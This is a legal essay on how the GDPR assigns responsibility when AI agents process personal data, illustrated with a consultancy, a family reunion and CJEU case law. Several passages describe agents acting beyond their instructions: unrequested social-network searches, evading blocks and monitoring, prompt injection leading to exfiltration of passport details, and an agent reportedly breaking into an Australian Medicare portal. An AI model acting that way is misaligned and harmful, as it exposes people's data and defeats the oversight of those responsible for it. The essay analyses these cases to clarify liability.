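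The ICO expects organisations to assess this possibility. If an agent could infer and use special category data, the organisation needs a lawful basis and one of the exceptions for such data, and it must tell people what may happen. Alternatively, it can restrict the agent's ability to infer such data.

Restricting the agent is the realistic option for the consultancy. The consultancy has no use for the information, and the ICO notes that explicit consent is difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. The guest only asked for a meal. That request may itself reveal a religious belief, so the consultancy has to handle it carefully too, but it does need the request to feed the guest.

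*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats inferred information as a separate state, with its own questions of accuracy, legal basis and retention. This separation is useful here because a good reason to read the guest's email does not automatically justify storing a conclusion drawn from it. The conclusion may also be wrong, since people who aren't Jewish sometimes ask for kosher food. The ICO reports concerns that one inaccurate entry in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions.

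### How broad can a purpose be?

The consultancy could try to avoid these difficulties by stating a purpose so broad that it covers anything the agent might do. The ICO identifies this as a risk. According to the National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026), defenders of the existing law take a similar approach and think a controller can comply by declaring a broad operational objective at the outset.

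A broad purpose weakens data minimisation as well, because the purpose determines which data are necessary. The consultancy might choose among these descriptions:

- "Organising client visits" justifies using names, travel dates and dietary needs, and deleting most of them after the visit.
- "Managing relations with clients" might also justify keeping each guest's preferences for years.
- "Helping staff with their work" excludes almost nothing, so it is hardly a specified purpose at all.

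The ICO wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing and to use information in ways people can reasonably expect. A guest would expect the consultancy to pass a name to a hotel, but probably not to search a social network.

The National Law Review article argues that nobody can fix an agent's purposes in advance. In one of its examples, someone tells an agent to "map regional market sentiment", and the agent decides which forums to read, so the controller cannot know beforehand whether the agent will collect personal data. In another, an agent starts by counting a person's steps and later infers burnout or a heart condition.

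Under Article 6(4), a controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must generally assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. The controller considers, among other things, how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and what the consequences for the person could be. The paper argues that an agent cannot pause in the middle of a task for this assessment.

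The GDPR requires the purpose of processing to be specified, but not the steps for achieving it. A consultancy can know why it is organising a visit without knowing which hotel websites its agent will compare. The agent can also pause to ask a person for permission to use personal data in a new way, and that person could then consider whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose. But frequent requests would use up much of the time the agent saves, and a busy employee would probably approve most of them without much thought.

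The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about a new purpose before it uses their data for it, so updating the privacy policy afterwards is not enough either. *Rise of the (Helpful) Machines*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, advises controllers to be ready to update their privacy policies regularly, because an agent may start processing data for a new purpose. But if the consultancy learns about the social-network search from the agent's logs, it is already too late to tell people beforehand.

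The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much information an agent should be able to see at the start. Some wanted users to choose the data and systems in advance, and perhaps give it access to more once it had proved reliable. Others preferred wider access from the beginning, because context helps an agent perform better. For example, if the consultancy's agent could read only messages from the eight guests, it might miss an email in which an assistant mentions that one of them uses a wheelchair.

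The ICO requires a justifiable reason for access, and does not accept the possibility that information might be useful one day as such a reason. It compares this to least privilege, a security principle under which each person or program gets only the access needed for its task. The consultancy could let the agent search for messages about the visit without giving it access to the whole mailbox.

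But limiting each source separately may not be enough. IAPP's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* points out that agents routinely combine customer records, transaction logs, earlier sessions and data from outside suppliers, and can easily go beyond the purposes people were told about. A calendar that shows a guest is never available on Friday evenings reveals little by itself, but together with a request for kosher meals it may suggest the guest's religion.

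The rules for processors offer a sensible limit on what an agent may decide. A controller may let a processor choose the non-essential means, so it could let an agent make the same kind of choice, such as which hotel website to search first. The controller would decide in advance on the types of data, the people concerned, the retention period and the kinds of recipient. The agent would need a person's approval to go outside those limits. Some of its steps would still be unpredictable, but it could no longer choose the essential means by itself.

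### Are the provider's settings decisions about the data?

The consultancy can set these limits only if the product lets it. On a rival reading of the GDPR, the agent provider is a joint controller because it sets the parameters within which the agent acts. The provider sets the agent's tools, its memory, and the default permissions that affect what data it can read. It may also write hidden instructions, which its software adds to each task, usually without showing them to the user. These can direct the model to look for certain facts and record them.

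All of these parameters affect the essential means. In *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the CJEU treated a page operator's choice of filters for visitor statistics as setting parameters. An agent provider's settings can affect the processing much more than those filters did.

Mason Hayes & Curran comes close to this reading but does not say that a provider becomes a joint controller by choosing the defaults. It advises organisations that develop and deploy agents to consider how to keep influence over an agent's parameters, so that they can show they are controllers.

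The best objection to treating the provider as a controller is that designing a product is different from deciding about particular processing. The provider writes its hidden instructions before it has heard of the consultancy or its guests. In recital 78, the legislature only encouraged producers to take data protection into account, which would make little sense if designing a product by itself made them controllers.

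This is convincing for a company that sells a program and has no further involvement, but less so for a provider that runs the agent on its own servers, adds hidden instructions to every task and can change them overnight. It also matters how specific the instructions are. "Remember useful facts" leaves open what the agent will record, while "Record guests' dietary and religious requirements" settles which data to process and about which group of people. The provider can settle this without knowing the guests' names, just as Fashion ID installed the Like button without knowing who would visit its website.

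The objection also creates a problem for Reed and colleagues. The provider designed the agent, and the consultancy subscribed to it, before the guest wrote about meals. If a general choice made in advance cannot determine the means of later processing, neither can the consultancy's choice of an agent.

The two companies differ in their purposes. The consultancy wants the visit to happen, whereas the provider is paid for its service and may have no interest in the visit. The consultancy is therefore the controller mainly because the processing serves its purpose, and its choice of an agent is only supporting evidence. Reed and colleagues' conclusion is thus sound for reading the mail and booking the hotel, but weaker for a search that served none of the consultancy's purposes.

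The provider would be a joint controller if, for example, it instructed the agent to record guests' preferences both to help the consultancy and to build a database of travellers to sell to hotels. The provider would then have decided which data to collect and would have its own reason for collecting them.

### Tools that shape the processing

Ana Beduschi, a professor at the University of Exeter, also starts from the organisation that uses the agent. According to the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she argues in a 2026 study that agents are sophisticated tools that people or organisations deploy, not controllers. She recognises that they may shape the processing by selecting methods, the order of tasks or strategies that change along the way. She considers the GDPR an appropriate baseline, but not sufficient by itself.

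A controller could also leave most of the choices she lists to a processor. The word "tool" describes an agent less well when the agent selects the data or the purpose, as it did with the inference about religion. Legally, however, the agent is still a tool and cannot itself be responsible.

Beduschi also warns that agents may make it harder to exercise the rights of access, portability and erasure. Erasure is difficult when personal data have already influenced an agent's later decisions. If the guest asks the consultancy to delete the inference, which the consultancy did not know it held, the consultancy can remove the entry from the agent's memory. But the agent may already have used the entry to choose a restaurant for another visit and saved that choice as a successful plan, so the consultancy would also have to trace how the entry influenced later decisions.

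She recommends that developers build in measures that support data protection and oversight. Deployers should check that these measures are switched on, carry out impact assessments where appropriate, audit the agent's output and report incidents that may require a change to its goals. As agents become more autonomous, she would rely less on human involvement in individual steps and more on continuous oversight of the whole system, including the ability to stop it.

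This division fits what each party can do more closely than a rule that leaves everything to the deployer. But the consultancy can only switch on safeguards that someone has built, and the GDPR's duty of data protection by design applies only to controllers.

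## Who answers when an agent goes beyond its instructions?

A consultancy's agent may do something nobody asked for, even if the consultancy limits it carefully. The CJEU has already ruled on who answers when employees and contractors exceed their instructions. Two judgments of December 2023 concern fines, which a supervisory authority can impose only if it establishes that the company was at fault. A judgment of April 2024 concerns compensation, where the law presumes fault and the company has to disprove it.

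### The Lithuanian health centre and its app

In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the head of the National Public Health Centre to acquire an IT system for tracking people exposed to COVID-19. Someone claiming to represent the centre then emailed the company ITSS to say the centre had chosen it to build a mobile app. Several of the centre's employees wrote to ITSS about the questions the app should ask. The app went online in April with a privacy policy that named both the centre and ITSS as controllers. By late May, 3,802 people had entered details such as their names, addresses and personal identification numbers.

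The centre never bought the app or authorised its release, and in June it called off the purchase for lack of money. The Lithuanian data protection authority fined the centre €12,000 and ITSS €3,000 as joint controllers. The centre then called ITSS the sole controller, and ITSS replied that it was only a processor acting on the centre's instructions.

In *Case C‑683/21* (2023), the CJEU held that Lithuania's National Public Health Centre could be the controller for a Covid-19 app even though it had processed no data, signed no contract and approved no specific operation. The centre had commissioned the app for its own purpose, managing the pandemic, and had helped decide which questions the app included. It would avoid responsibility for the released app only if it had expressly objected before the release.

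The Court also held that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor does, because a controller answers for processing that others carry out on its behalf. This does not apply if the processor handled the data:

- for its own purposes;
- in a way that is incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements the controller had set; or
- in a way to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

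In these situations the processor counts as a controller under Article 28(10) and answers for the processing itself.

The Court's wording is broader than Article 28(10), which covers only a processor that determines purposes and means. Read literally, it would make a payroll company a controller for forgetting to lock a folder that its contract required it to lock. The customer would then no longer be responsible for its contractor's mistakes. It makes more sense to treat a processor as a controller only if it made its own decision about why or how to use the data.

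The judgment never mentions AI, but Elspeth Guild, a law professor, sees it as the Grand Chamber's first on responsibility for AI tools that use personal data (*When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, 2024). Guild is right that it matters for organisations that commission software. But the app in this case asked questions that the centre had helped to write, whereas an agent may decide for itself what to find out.

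### When is a company at fault?

In both December judgments, the Court required intent or negligence for a fine, rejecting several governments' argument that member states could allow fines without fault. The threshold is fairly low. A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. Its management need not have taken part in the conduct or known about it.

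The other judgment, the CJEU's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), concerned a property group with about 163,000 homes. The Berlin data protection authority found that the group kept tenants' data in an electronic archive and could not show that it still needed the data. In 2019 it fined the parent company about €14.4 million. According to the Berlin court that referred the case, German law allowed such a fine only if the authority could attribute the infringement to an identified person in a senior position.

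The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit this condition. A company is liable for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the authority does not have to identify that person. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that a Berlin court upheld the fine in June 2026 but reduced it to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked on a technical solution.

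This makes it easier to fine a company for what its agent did, since there may be no employee who ordered it. But the Court was referring to people who act for a company, and an agent is not a person. The law firm Heuking (2023) points out that the Court did not explain how to establish a company's intent or negligence separately from an individual's conduct. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, the judgment comes close to imposing liability for merely causing an infringement, because the Court seems to assume that infringements result from poor organisation.

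On that reading, an authority could fine the consultancy for almost anything its agent did, and the requirement of fault would mean very little. An authority should have to identify something the consultancy did badly, such as connecting the agent to every mailbox in the company or ignoring a warning in the product's documentation.

### Employees who disobey

A German lawyer subscribed to juris, a publisher of legal information, and withdrew his consent to its advertising. The company kept sending it, and some of it contained a code that opened an online form with his personal data. He claimed the costs of a bailiff and a notary, and compensation for losing control of his data. The company answered that it had a system for handling objections, that individual employees had made mistakes, and that preventing every mistake would be prohibitively expensive.

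According to *Art 82 (1) GDPR* (Lambert, 2026), the CJEU held in this case (C-741/21) that a controller must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly, so it can't avoid paying compensation just by showing that one of them didn't. The controller avoids paying only if it proves that there is no causal link between its own possible breach and the damage, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms.

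The Court also held that multiple infringements do not increase the compensation if they concern the same processing. If an agent emails a guest's details to the wrong address 40 times, the consultancy owes no more than it would for one email unless the guest suffers more damage.

An employer's responsibility for its staff has a limit. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an employee who uses the employer's data for private purposes, such as looking up a former partner, becomes a controller for that use. The employer may still be held responsible for poor security.

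### Why an agent is neither an employee nor a processor

An agent cannot be an employee or a processor, because it is neither a person nor an organisation. Legally it is a tool, so the consultancy's position on compensation is at least as difficult as that of juris. If a controller can't blame an employee who ignored its instructions, it can hardly blame software it chose. The agent also cannot become a controller by pursuing private ends, as an employee can, because in law it has no purposes of its own.

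Reed and colleagues doubt that comparisons with staff, human agents or machines go far enough. They note that legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible person took. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works.

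This is a better argument against fines than against compensation. A company is not negligent if it fails to prevent something that nobody could have foreseen. In a claim for compensation, however, the consultancy has to prove that it was not responsible, and choosing software that nobody can predict makes that harder. Whether the risk was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. The consultancy could not have known that its agent would look up this guest on this social network, but it could have known that agents sometimes look for information nobody requested, because the ICO has publicly warned of it.

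The comparison with a processor does work for the company that provides the agent. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers for the consultancy, it is normally a processor, and the exception from the Lithuanian case may apply to it. If the consultancy runs the same agent on its own computers, no processor is involved, so responsibility for the search cannot move to another company, even though the intrusion on the guest is the same.

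### Three kinds of departure

The following cases assume that the provider hosts the consultancy's agent and is its processor.

| What the agent does | Who may have to pay a fine | Who owes damages |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads an instruction | Consultancy, if it was negligent | Consultancy; also the provider, if it breached a processor's duty |
| Takes a step nobody requested | Consultancy, if it negligently left the agent free to do so; provider instead, if the exception applies and it was at fault | Consultancy; provider as controller, if the exception applies |
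| Follows text that an outsider planted | Consultancy or provider, each for its own negligent security | Consultancy, provider or both, depending on whose security failed; the outsider too, if anyone can find them |

#### A misread instruction

Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the guests "the plan for Thursday". The agent sends all eight guests the internal planning sheet, which shows who needs kosher meals and who takes medication. This resembles the *juris* case, because the consultancy wanted the task done and something went wrong while the agent was doing it. The consultancy can't use the exception, because it asked the agent to message these people. If a court awards a guest €300 in compensation, the consultancy has to pay it.

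A fine is less certain because the authority would have to show negligence, for instance that the consultancy let the agent send attachments outside the company without any check. If the infringement is minor, the authority can issue a reprimand instead. The provider is liable to the guest only if it breached one of a processor's own duties, and selling an agent that often misunderstands people is not necessarily such a breach. The consultancy would have to base any claim against the provider on their contract or on product liability.

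#### A step nobody requested

The search on the social network is harder to classify, because the consultancy neither instructed the agent to search nor forbade it.

The consultancy would probably owe any damages, because it wanted the visit and gave the agent the freedom to arrange it. It could be fined if it should have restricted that freedom. But the consultancy also has the most to gain in this case from arguing that its provider went beyond their agreement.

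#### Text planted by an outsider

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides text in a web page or message so that an agent treats it as an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists this among the emerging threats to people who use agents. Suppose the hidden text causes the agent to send the outsider the guests' passport details.

The outsider is a controller for the stolen data, but the guests will probably never find that person. As in the case about Bulgaria's tax agency, the attack does not by itself excuse the consultancy, which must show that its security was appropriate. It could, for example, have required the agent to get an employee's approval before sending identity documents to anyone new.

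The provider has its own security duty and is better able to test how the agent reacts to planted text. If both companies failed in their duties, a guest can claim the full amount from either.

The consultancy did not consent to the theft, so a literal reading of the exception would make the provider a controller. That would be a mistake, because the outsider made the decision. It is better to treat the provider as a processor whose security may have been inadequate. Both companies then keep their duties, and a court can consider what each could have done to prevent the attack. The GDPR handles this departure better than the unrequested search, because its security rules bind both companies regardless of who chose the purpose.

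### Two companies that blame each other

If the guest complains about the search, the consultancy can argue that the provider must be the controller, because the consultancy asked for help with a visit and nobody could reasonably think it had consented to research into a guest's private life. The provider can reply that it has no interest in the guest and merely ran the agent its customer chose, on instructions the customer's employee typed. The health centre and ITSS had much the same argument.

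The provider has the stronger argument if the consultancy set no limits. The health centre could be a controller without agreeing to specific operations because it had started and shaped the project and, unless the Lithuanian court found otherwise, had not objected in time. The consultancy could not object to a search it did not know about, but it could have blocked social networks beforehand.

Suppose the consultancy did block them and the agent found a way around the block. Reed and colleagues warn that training may reward agents for evading monitoring and restrictions that obstruct their goal. The search would then be incompatible with the framework the consultancy had set, and under the Court's wording, the provider would be a controller. This is awkward because the provider still had no purpose of its own and may not have known the block would fail.

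The authority might then be unable to fine anyone. The consultancy would not be responsible for the search, and the provider would be responsible but perhaps not negligent. The result would be different if, for instance, the provider's own tests had shown that the agent ignored such blocks and it had sold the agent anyway.

The authority could still order a company to change or stop the processing, because the Court's fault requirement applies to fines. Italy's authority used such a power in March 2023, when it temporarily banned ChatGPT. According to Reed and colleagues' description of the decision, the system had been including personal data in its answers without a legal ground.

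The guest's claim for compensation is less likely to fail completely. The Court set out the exception in an answer about fines, but a provider that counts as a controller under Article 28(10) is also a controller for compensation claims, and the law would presume it was at fault. The consultancy could still be liable for its own breach, such as giving the agent more access than the task required, if that breach contributed to the damage.

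However, the guest cannot know which limits the consultancy had set or whether the agent evaded them. Courts should therefore treat the consultancy as the controller until it proves that the exception applies. This would fit the burden of proof in Article 82 and give the consultancy a reason to put its limits in writing.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that another company may control the logs needed to reconstruct what an agent did. More detailed logs would help, but they would also contain more information about the guests. The paper's suggestions include restricting access to incident records by role and keeping routine data for a different period from evidence that a regulator may need.

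Companies may also prefer to monitor less. Reed and colleagues observe that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the company doing it, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. The Court's test of fault partly removes this advantage, because claiming ignorance doesn't help a company that could not have been unaware of the problem. The advantage remains when only close monitoring would have revealed the risk.

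### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had not asked the agent to break in, and it was running without the safeguards usual in the company's public models.

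OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It reported finding no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

The matter therefore fell under Australian law, and the GDPR's roles did not decide it. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie cited unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of a relevant federal offence, but could not say whether anyone had committed it. An agent can't have intent or knowledge in law, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person had them. Hattie expected this to be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor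 foresaw.

If the GDPR had applied and the agent had taken patients' records, OpenAI would have had no customer or supplier to blame, because it had trained the model, built the agent and given it the task. It told Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". Under *juris*, a controller cannot avoid paying compensation just by giving a similar answer about an employee. To impose a fine, an authority would have had to show at least negligence, and the decision to run an agent with internet access but without the usual safeguards would have been strong evidence of it.

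Services Australia would also have been a controller, since the records were its own. The patients could have claimed compensation from it if inadequate security had let the agent in. They would have had more trouble identifying OpenAI, since even the agency learned which company was involved only when OpenAI wrote to it, four weeks after recording the incident. That is far longer than the 72 hours the GDPR allows for notifying the data protection authority of a breach.

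The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. These include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such offences usually depend on a company's precautions rather than its intentions, so prosecutors would avoid much of the difficulty Hattie described. The review creates no new duty, as EconoTimes notes in *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

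## What does a private person answer for when using a personal agent?

The GDPR may not apply to someone who uses an agent at home. Article 2(2)(c), known as the household exemption, excludes what a natural person does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Someone covered by the exemption needs no legal ground for using other people's data, doesn't have to inform them, and owes them no compensation under Article 82.

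Under Recital 18 of the GDPR (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*), a personal or household activity must have no connection to a profession or business. Examples in the recital are writing letters, keeping addresses and using social networks. Under the same recital, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such activities.

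### A parish website and a camera under the eaves

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. In late 1998 she made web pages for parishioners on her home computer. They described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, gave some telephone numbers, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450) for the pages, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003).

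In the CJEU's *Lindqvist* case, the defendant argued that data protection law should not cover a private person's leisure activity. The European Commission wanted it to cover non-commercial web pages, partly because some people publish them to disparage others. The Court held that the household exemption covers only activities in a person's private or family life, which does not include publishing data on the internet for "an indefinite number of people". It also held that a reference to a colleague's foot injury was health data. The Court left it to national courts to balance these rules against freedom of expression.

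In the CJEU's *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), a householder fixed a camera under the eaves of his home because unknown people had repeatedly attacked his family and broken their windows. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. After another attack, the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection authority whether the camera was lawful, and the authority found that the householder had broken the law.

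The Court held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered part of a public space and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting". It read the exemption narrowly because the exemption limits a fundamental right and covers only "purely" personal activity. But letters and address books remain exempt even if they happen to concern other people's private lives.

The decision in *Lindqvist* depended on who could see the data, and the one in *Ryneš* on where the data came from. An agent can raise both problems in a single task.

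In July 2026 the English High Court applied *Lindqvist* in *Phillips v Oloffs*, a dispute about mooring fees at a yacht club. 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026) explains that the judge exempted a member's posts in closed WhatsApp and Facebook groups but not his campaign website, although it had few visitors. The website ruling was preliminary. According to the law firm RPC's *Take 10* (2026), the judge found that the claimant had a realistic prospect of winning that point at trial, but doubted that this claim was worth a trial by itself.

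### Organising a family reunion

Suppose a woman asks a personal agent to organise a reunion for 40 relatives, some of whom she has lost touch with.

| What the agent does | Is she exempt? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her address book and writes to relatives | Yes | Recital 18 names both activities |
| Notes that an aunt can't climb stairs after an operation | Yes, while the note stays private | Private correspondence may include health data |
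| Looks up three missing cousins on social networks | Probably | She is looking for her own relatives |
| Saves the profiles of 200 strangers with the same surname | Doubtful | Like the camera, it collects data about people outside her private life |
| Posts the invitation in a closed family group | Yes | Only relatives can see it |
| Posts a guest list, with the note about the aunt, on a public page | No | Anyone can see it |

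She most clearly loses the exemption when the agent publishes the guest list. *What is the household exemption?*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, also limits the exemption to data that is not made public. The agent could avoid the problem by publishing an invitation with only the date, the place and her own name, which would contain nobody else's data.

Neither judgment settles whether the household exemption covers the search. The phrase about looking outwards from a private setting can't be read literally, because it would then catch anyone who looked up a cousin online, and recital 18 expressly includes online activity in the exemption. Ryneš's camera recorded everyone who passed, whereas a search for three named cousins is more like using a telephone directory. The camera becomes a convincing comparison once the agent starts saving strangers' profiles.

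If she loses the exemption for the public page, the GDPR should not automatically apply to her letters as well. The English judge separated the group chats from the website in the same way. A commercial purpose can also end the exemption. If the woman were a travel agent and used the guest list to sell holidays, she would need to comply with the GDPR even if she never published the list.

The agent may publish the page without being asked, perhaps because the event site makes pages public by default. Similarly, PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports that users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, can unknowingly expose personal data to the public by configuring it wrongly.

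Lindqvist knew that she was publishing something. But the exemption depends on the activity, not the person's intent, so the woman could lose it without knowing that anything had been published. Even then, she would be a controller only if she had determined the purposes and means. A court would probably find that she had, because the invitation served her purpose and she chose the agent, particularly if she could have checked the page before it went online.

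### If the exemption applies

If the woman is exempt, the agent provider may be the only controller, but recital 18 does not make it one. The recital refers to controllers "or processors", so the provider still has to meet the definition of one or the other.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe themselves as controllers for personal accounts. On that basis, the aunt could ask the provider to delete the note about her operation. The provider would find the note as hard to justify as the record of the business guest's religion.

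However, that label fits the provider only when it acts for its own purposes, such as training and advertising. When it sends the aunt a letter about the reunion, it has no such purpose and looks like a processor acting for someone the GDPR does not cover. It would have to keep the letter secure, but nobody would have a controller's duty to explain the processing to the aunt or answer her requests.

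That is acceptable for an email service that carries a family letter, but less so for an agent that combines letters, calendars and search results. The ICO warned in January 2026 that personal assistants may accumulate a lot of personal information in one place, according to WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*.

Horizon (2020), a research institute at the University of Nottingham, argued that a smart doorbell's design fixes the purposes and means of processing in advance, so its owner controls only whether and when it collects data. Applied to agents, this argument would give the provider more responsibility. It fits an agent's built-in memory fairly well, but not the reunion, which was the woman's idea. The provider is therefore best seen as the controller for memory that also serves the provider's own business, but not for every letter the agent writes.

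An agent that runs on the woman's own computer leaves a larger gap in responsibility. Its maker doesn't process any data. If she connects it to a model on another company's servers, that company has duties for the data it receives. If the model runs on her computer too, there may be no controller with GDPR duties for the note about the aunt. The services the agent contacts would be responsible only for their own processing.

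### If the exemption does not apply

The privacy organisation noyb points out that private individuals have often counted as controllers since the *Lindqvist* judgment, sometimes for their own data, and that the GDPR kept this position despite criticism. The law has no category with lighter duties for private controllers.

The Czech authority found that Ryneš had filmed people without their consent, had not told them and had not registered the camera. The GDPR no longer requires general registration, but it does require controllers to have a legal ground and to inform the people concerned. The woman can reasonably ask her relatives before she puts their names on a public page, and she can take the page down if one of them objects.

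If the exemption doesn't cover the strangers' profiles the agent saved, she must normally inform those people within a month, as a controller that got their data from another source. Unlike Ryneš, who knew where his camera pointed and could have turned it, she may not know who they are or that the agent read their profiles. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* warns businesses that agents often leave no audit trail, which can make it impossible to answer requests for access or deletion. A private user is even less likely to be able to answer them.

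A controller need not inform people if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the Court mentioned the equivalent rule in *Ryneš*. It also said that the law could take account of Mr Ryneš's interest in protecting his family. A reunion is a weaker reason, though looking up a cousin is usually less intrusive than filming a street for months. But an interest of this kind is not enough to justify publishing health data about the aunt.

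After *Russmedia*, which Woods considers relevant to services beyond marketplaces, the event site might also be responsible for the page as a joint controller. This would help the aunt more than her niece. Suppose a court awards the aunt €500, holds the niece and the site liable, and assigns 80% of the responsibility to the site. The aunt can still claim the full €500 from her niece, who would then have to recover €400 from the site.

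### How much should a user have to foresee?

The ICO doubts that users can always govern an agent alone, because they may lack the skills and the agent's work may be too fast or complex for them to follow. It therefore puts part of the burden on suppliers.

interface's *AI agent classification*, a policy brief from a European think tank, argues that responsibility should shift to developers as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It compares this with Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer at certain levels of autonomy. But as Reed and colleagues note, that Act also provides for certification and what is effectively a driving test for the vehicle. Someone can download an agent and connect it to a mailbox without any such test.

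However, the woman set the goal and gave the agent access to her messages. Users know best what they want an agent to do, and they'd have less reason to restrict its access if they never had to answer for the results. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, takes a similar approach to harm caused by AI. According to *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the Taskforce's analysis suggests that "the AI did it" will rarely persuade a court, and that judges will instead ask what was foreseeable and whether the person took reasonable care.

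This is reasonable if it accounts for what an ordinary person can foresee. When the woman tells an agent to find missing cousins, she should expect it to search social networks, but she is less likely to expect it to save 200 strangers' profiles.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, distinguishes a user's goal from the steps an agent takes to reach it. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange speaking opportunities or meetings at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship. According to the paper, the user should be liable for the sponsorship only if they controlled or knowingly approved it, so it matters whether the interface gave them a meaningful chance to check the commitment first.

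The same test would work well for the reunion, because the provider can design a clear approval screen and the woman can read it. If the agent showed her the public page and she approved it, she should answer for publishing it. If the agent showed her only a button marked "Send invitations", the provider should bear more of the responsibility. However, under the GDPR the test could affect only a fine or how compensation is divided. The woman would still have to inform her relatives and answer their requests.

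### Employees and the agents they bring to work

An employee who uses the employer's agent for work is in a safer position than the woman organising a reunion. The household exemption does not cover this use, but the employer is normally the controller, so a client whose data the agent misuses has to turn to the employer.

If the employee used the same agent to organise a family reunion, the letters could still be a private matter. The employer would be responsible for the relatives' data in its own logs, because it decided to keep logs and how long to keep them.

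Some employees connect their work email to an agent their employer has not approved. The household exemption does not cover this either, since the activity is professional even if the employee pays for the account. The employer probably remains the controller, and after the *juris* ruling it cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that the employee ignored a ban.

But the employer can't change the agent's settings and may have no record of what it did. The employee has also disclosed clients' data to a provider that may use them for its own purposes. This disclosure can be a data breach the employer has to report.

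Some organisations have banned such agents. *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks* (2026), a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, tells users not to install OpenClaw on machines connected to the campus network or use it to process any personal data. In Europe, a ban like this could help an employer show that it was not negligent and should not be fined, especially if the employer also blocked the software and offered staff an approved agent. An employer that knew its staff were using their own agents and welcomed the faster work would have a much weaker case.

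If a salesperson uses a personal agent to copy their employer's client list and start a rival business, the salesperson becomes the controller for that use. The household exemption does not apply, because the purpose is commercial.

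## Can contracts keep up with agents that choose tools and other agents as they work?

When an employer approves an agent, it signs a contract with the agent's provider. During a task, the agent may then send a client's data to a service that neither company knew of beforehand. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent may decide to call a completely new tool because it is more efficient, while an organisation's controls tend to be static.

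A controller must carry out several of its duties, such as informing people, before processing starts. According to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, an organisation that has had no chance to do so may therefore have to limit its agent.

A common recommendation is to make an inventory. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The Council of Europe, which oversees a privacy treaty separate from EU law, drafted similar advice for controllers in August 2026 and planned to adopt it in November, according to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026). But an inventory is only accurate while the tools stay the same. If the agent can add tools, either the inventory has to update automatically or the agent has to be restricted to what the inventory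 lists.

### What has to be settled before the data move

Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how far down a chain of processors a controller has to look. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, however low the risk. Choosing who receives the data is an essential means of processing, so the controller has to make that choice.

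If a processor asks permission to engage a particular company and gets no answer in time, it must treat the request as refused. A general authorisation is more flexible, but the controller still needs time to object to each new company. If the contract allows 14 days for objections and the agent needs ten minutes to organise the client visit, a sub-processor that the agent discovers during the task cannot be added to the list in time.

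| Document | What it has to settle | Can a new service join during a task? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to guests | Recipients or categories of recipients | Yes, if it belongs to a category in the notice |
| Record of processing | Categories of recipients | Yes, on the same condition |
| Processor contract | Parties, data, purpose and duration | Only if it accepts the contract first |
| Specific authorisation | Name, activity and period | Only after the controller says yes |
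| General authorisation | A list, and time to object to changes | Not before that time has passed |
| Joint-controller arrangement | Who the parties are and what each does | Only if the parties agree on their duties |

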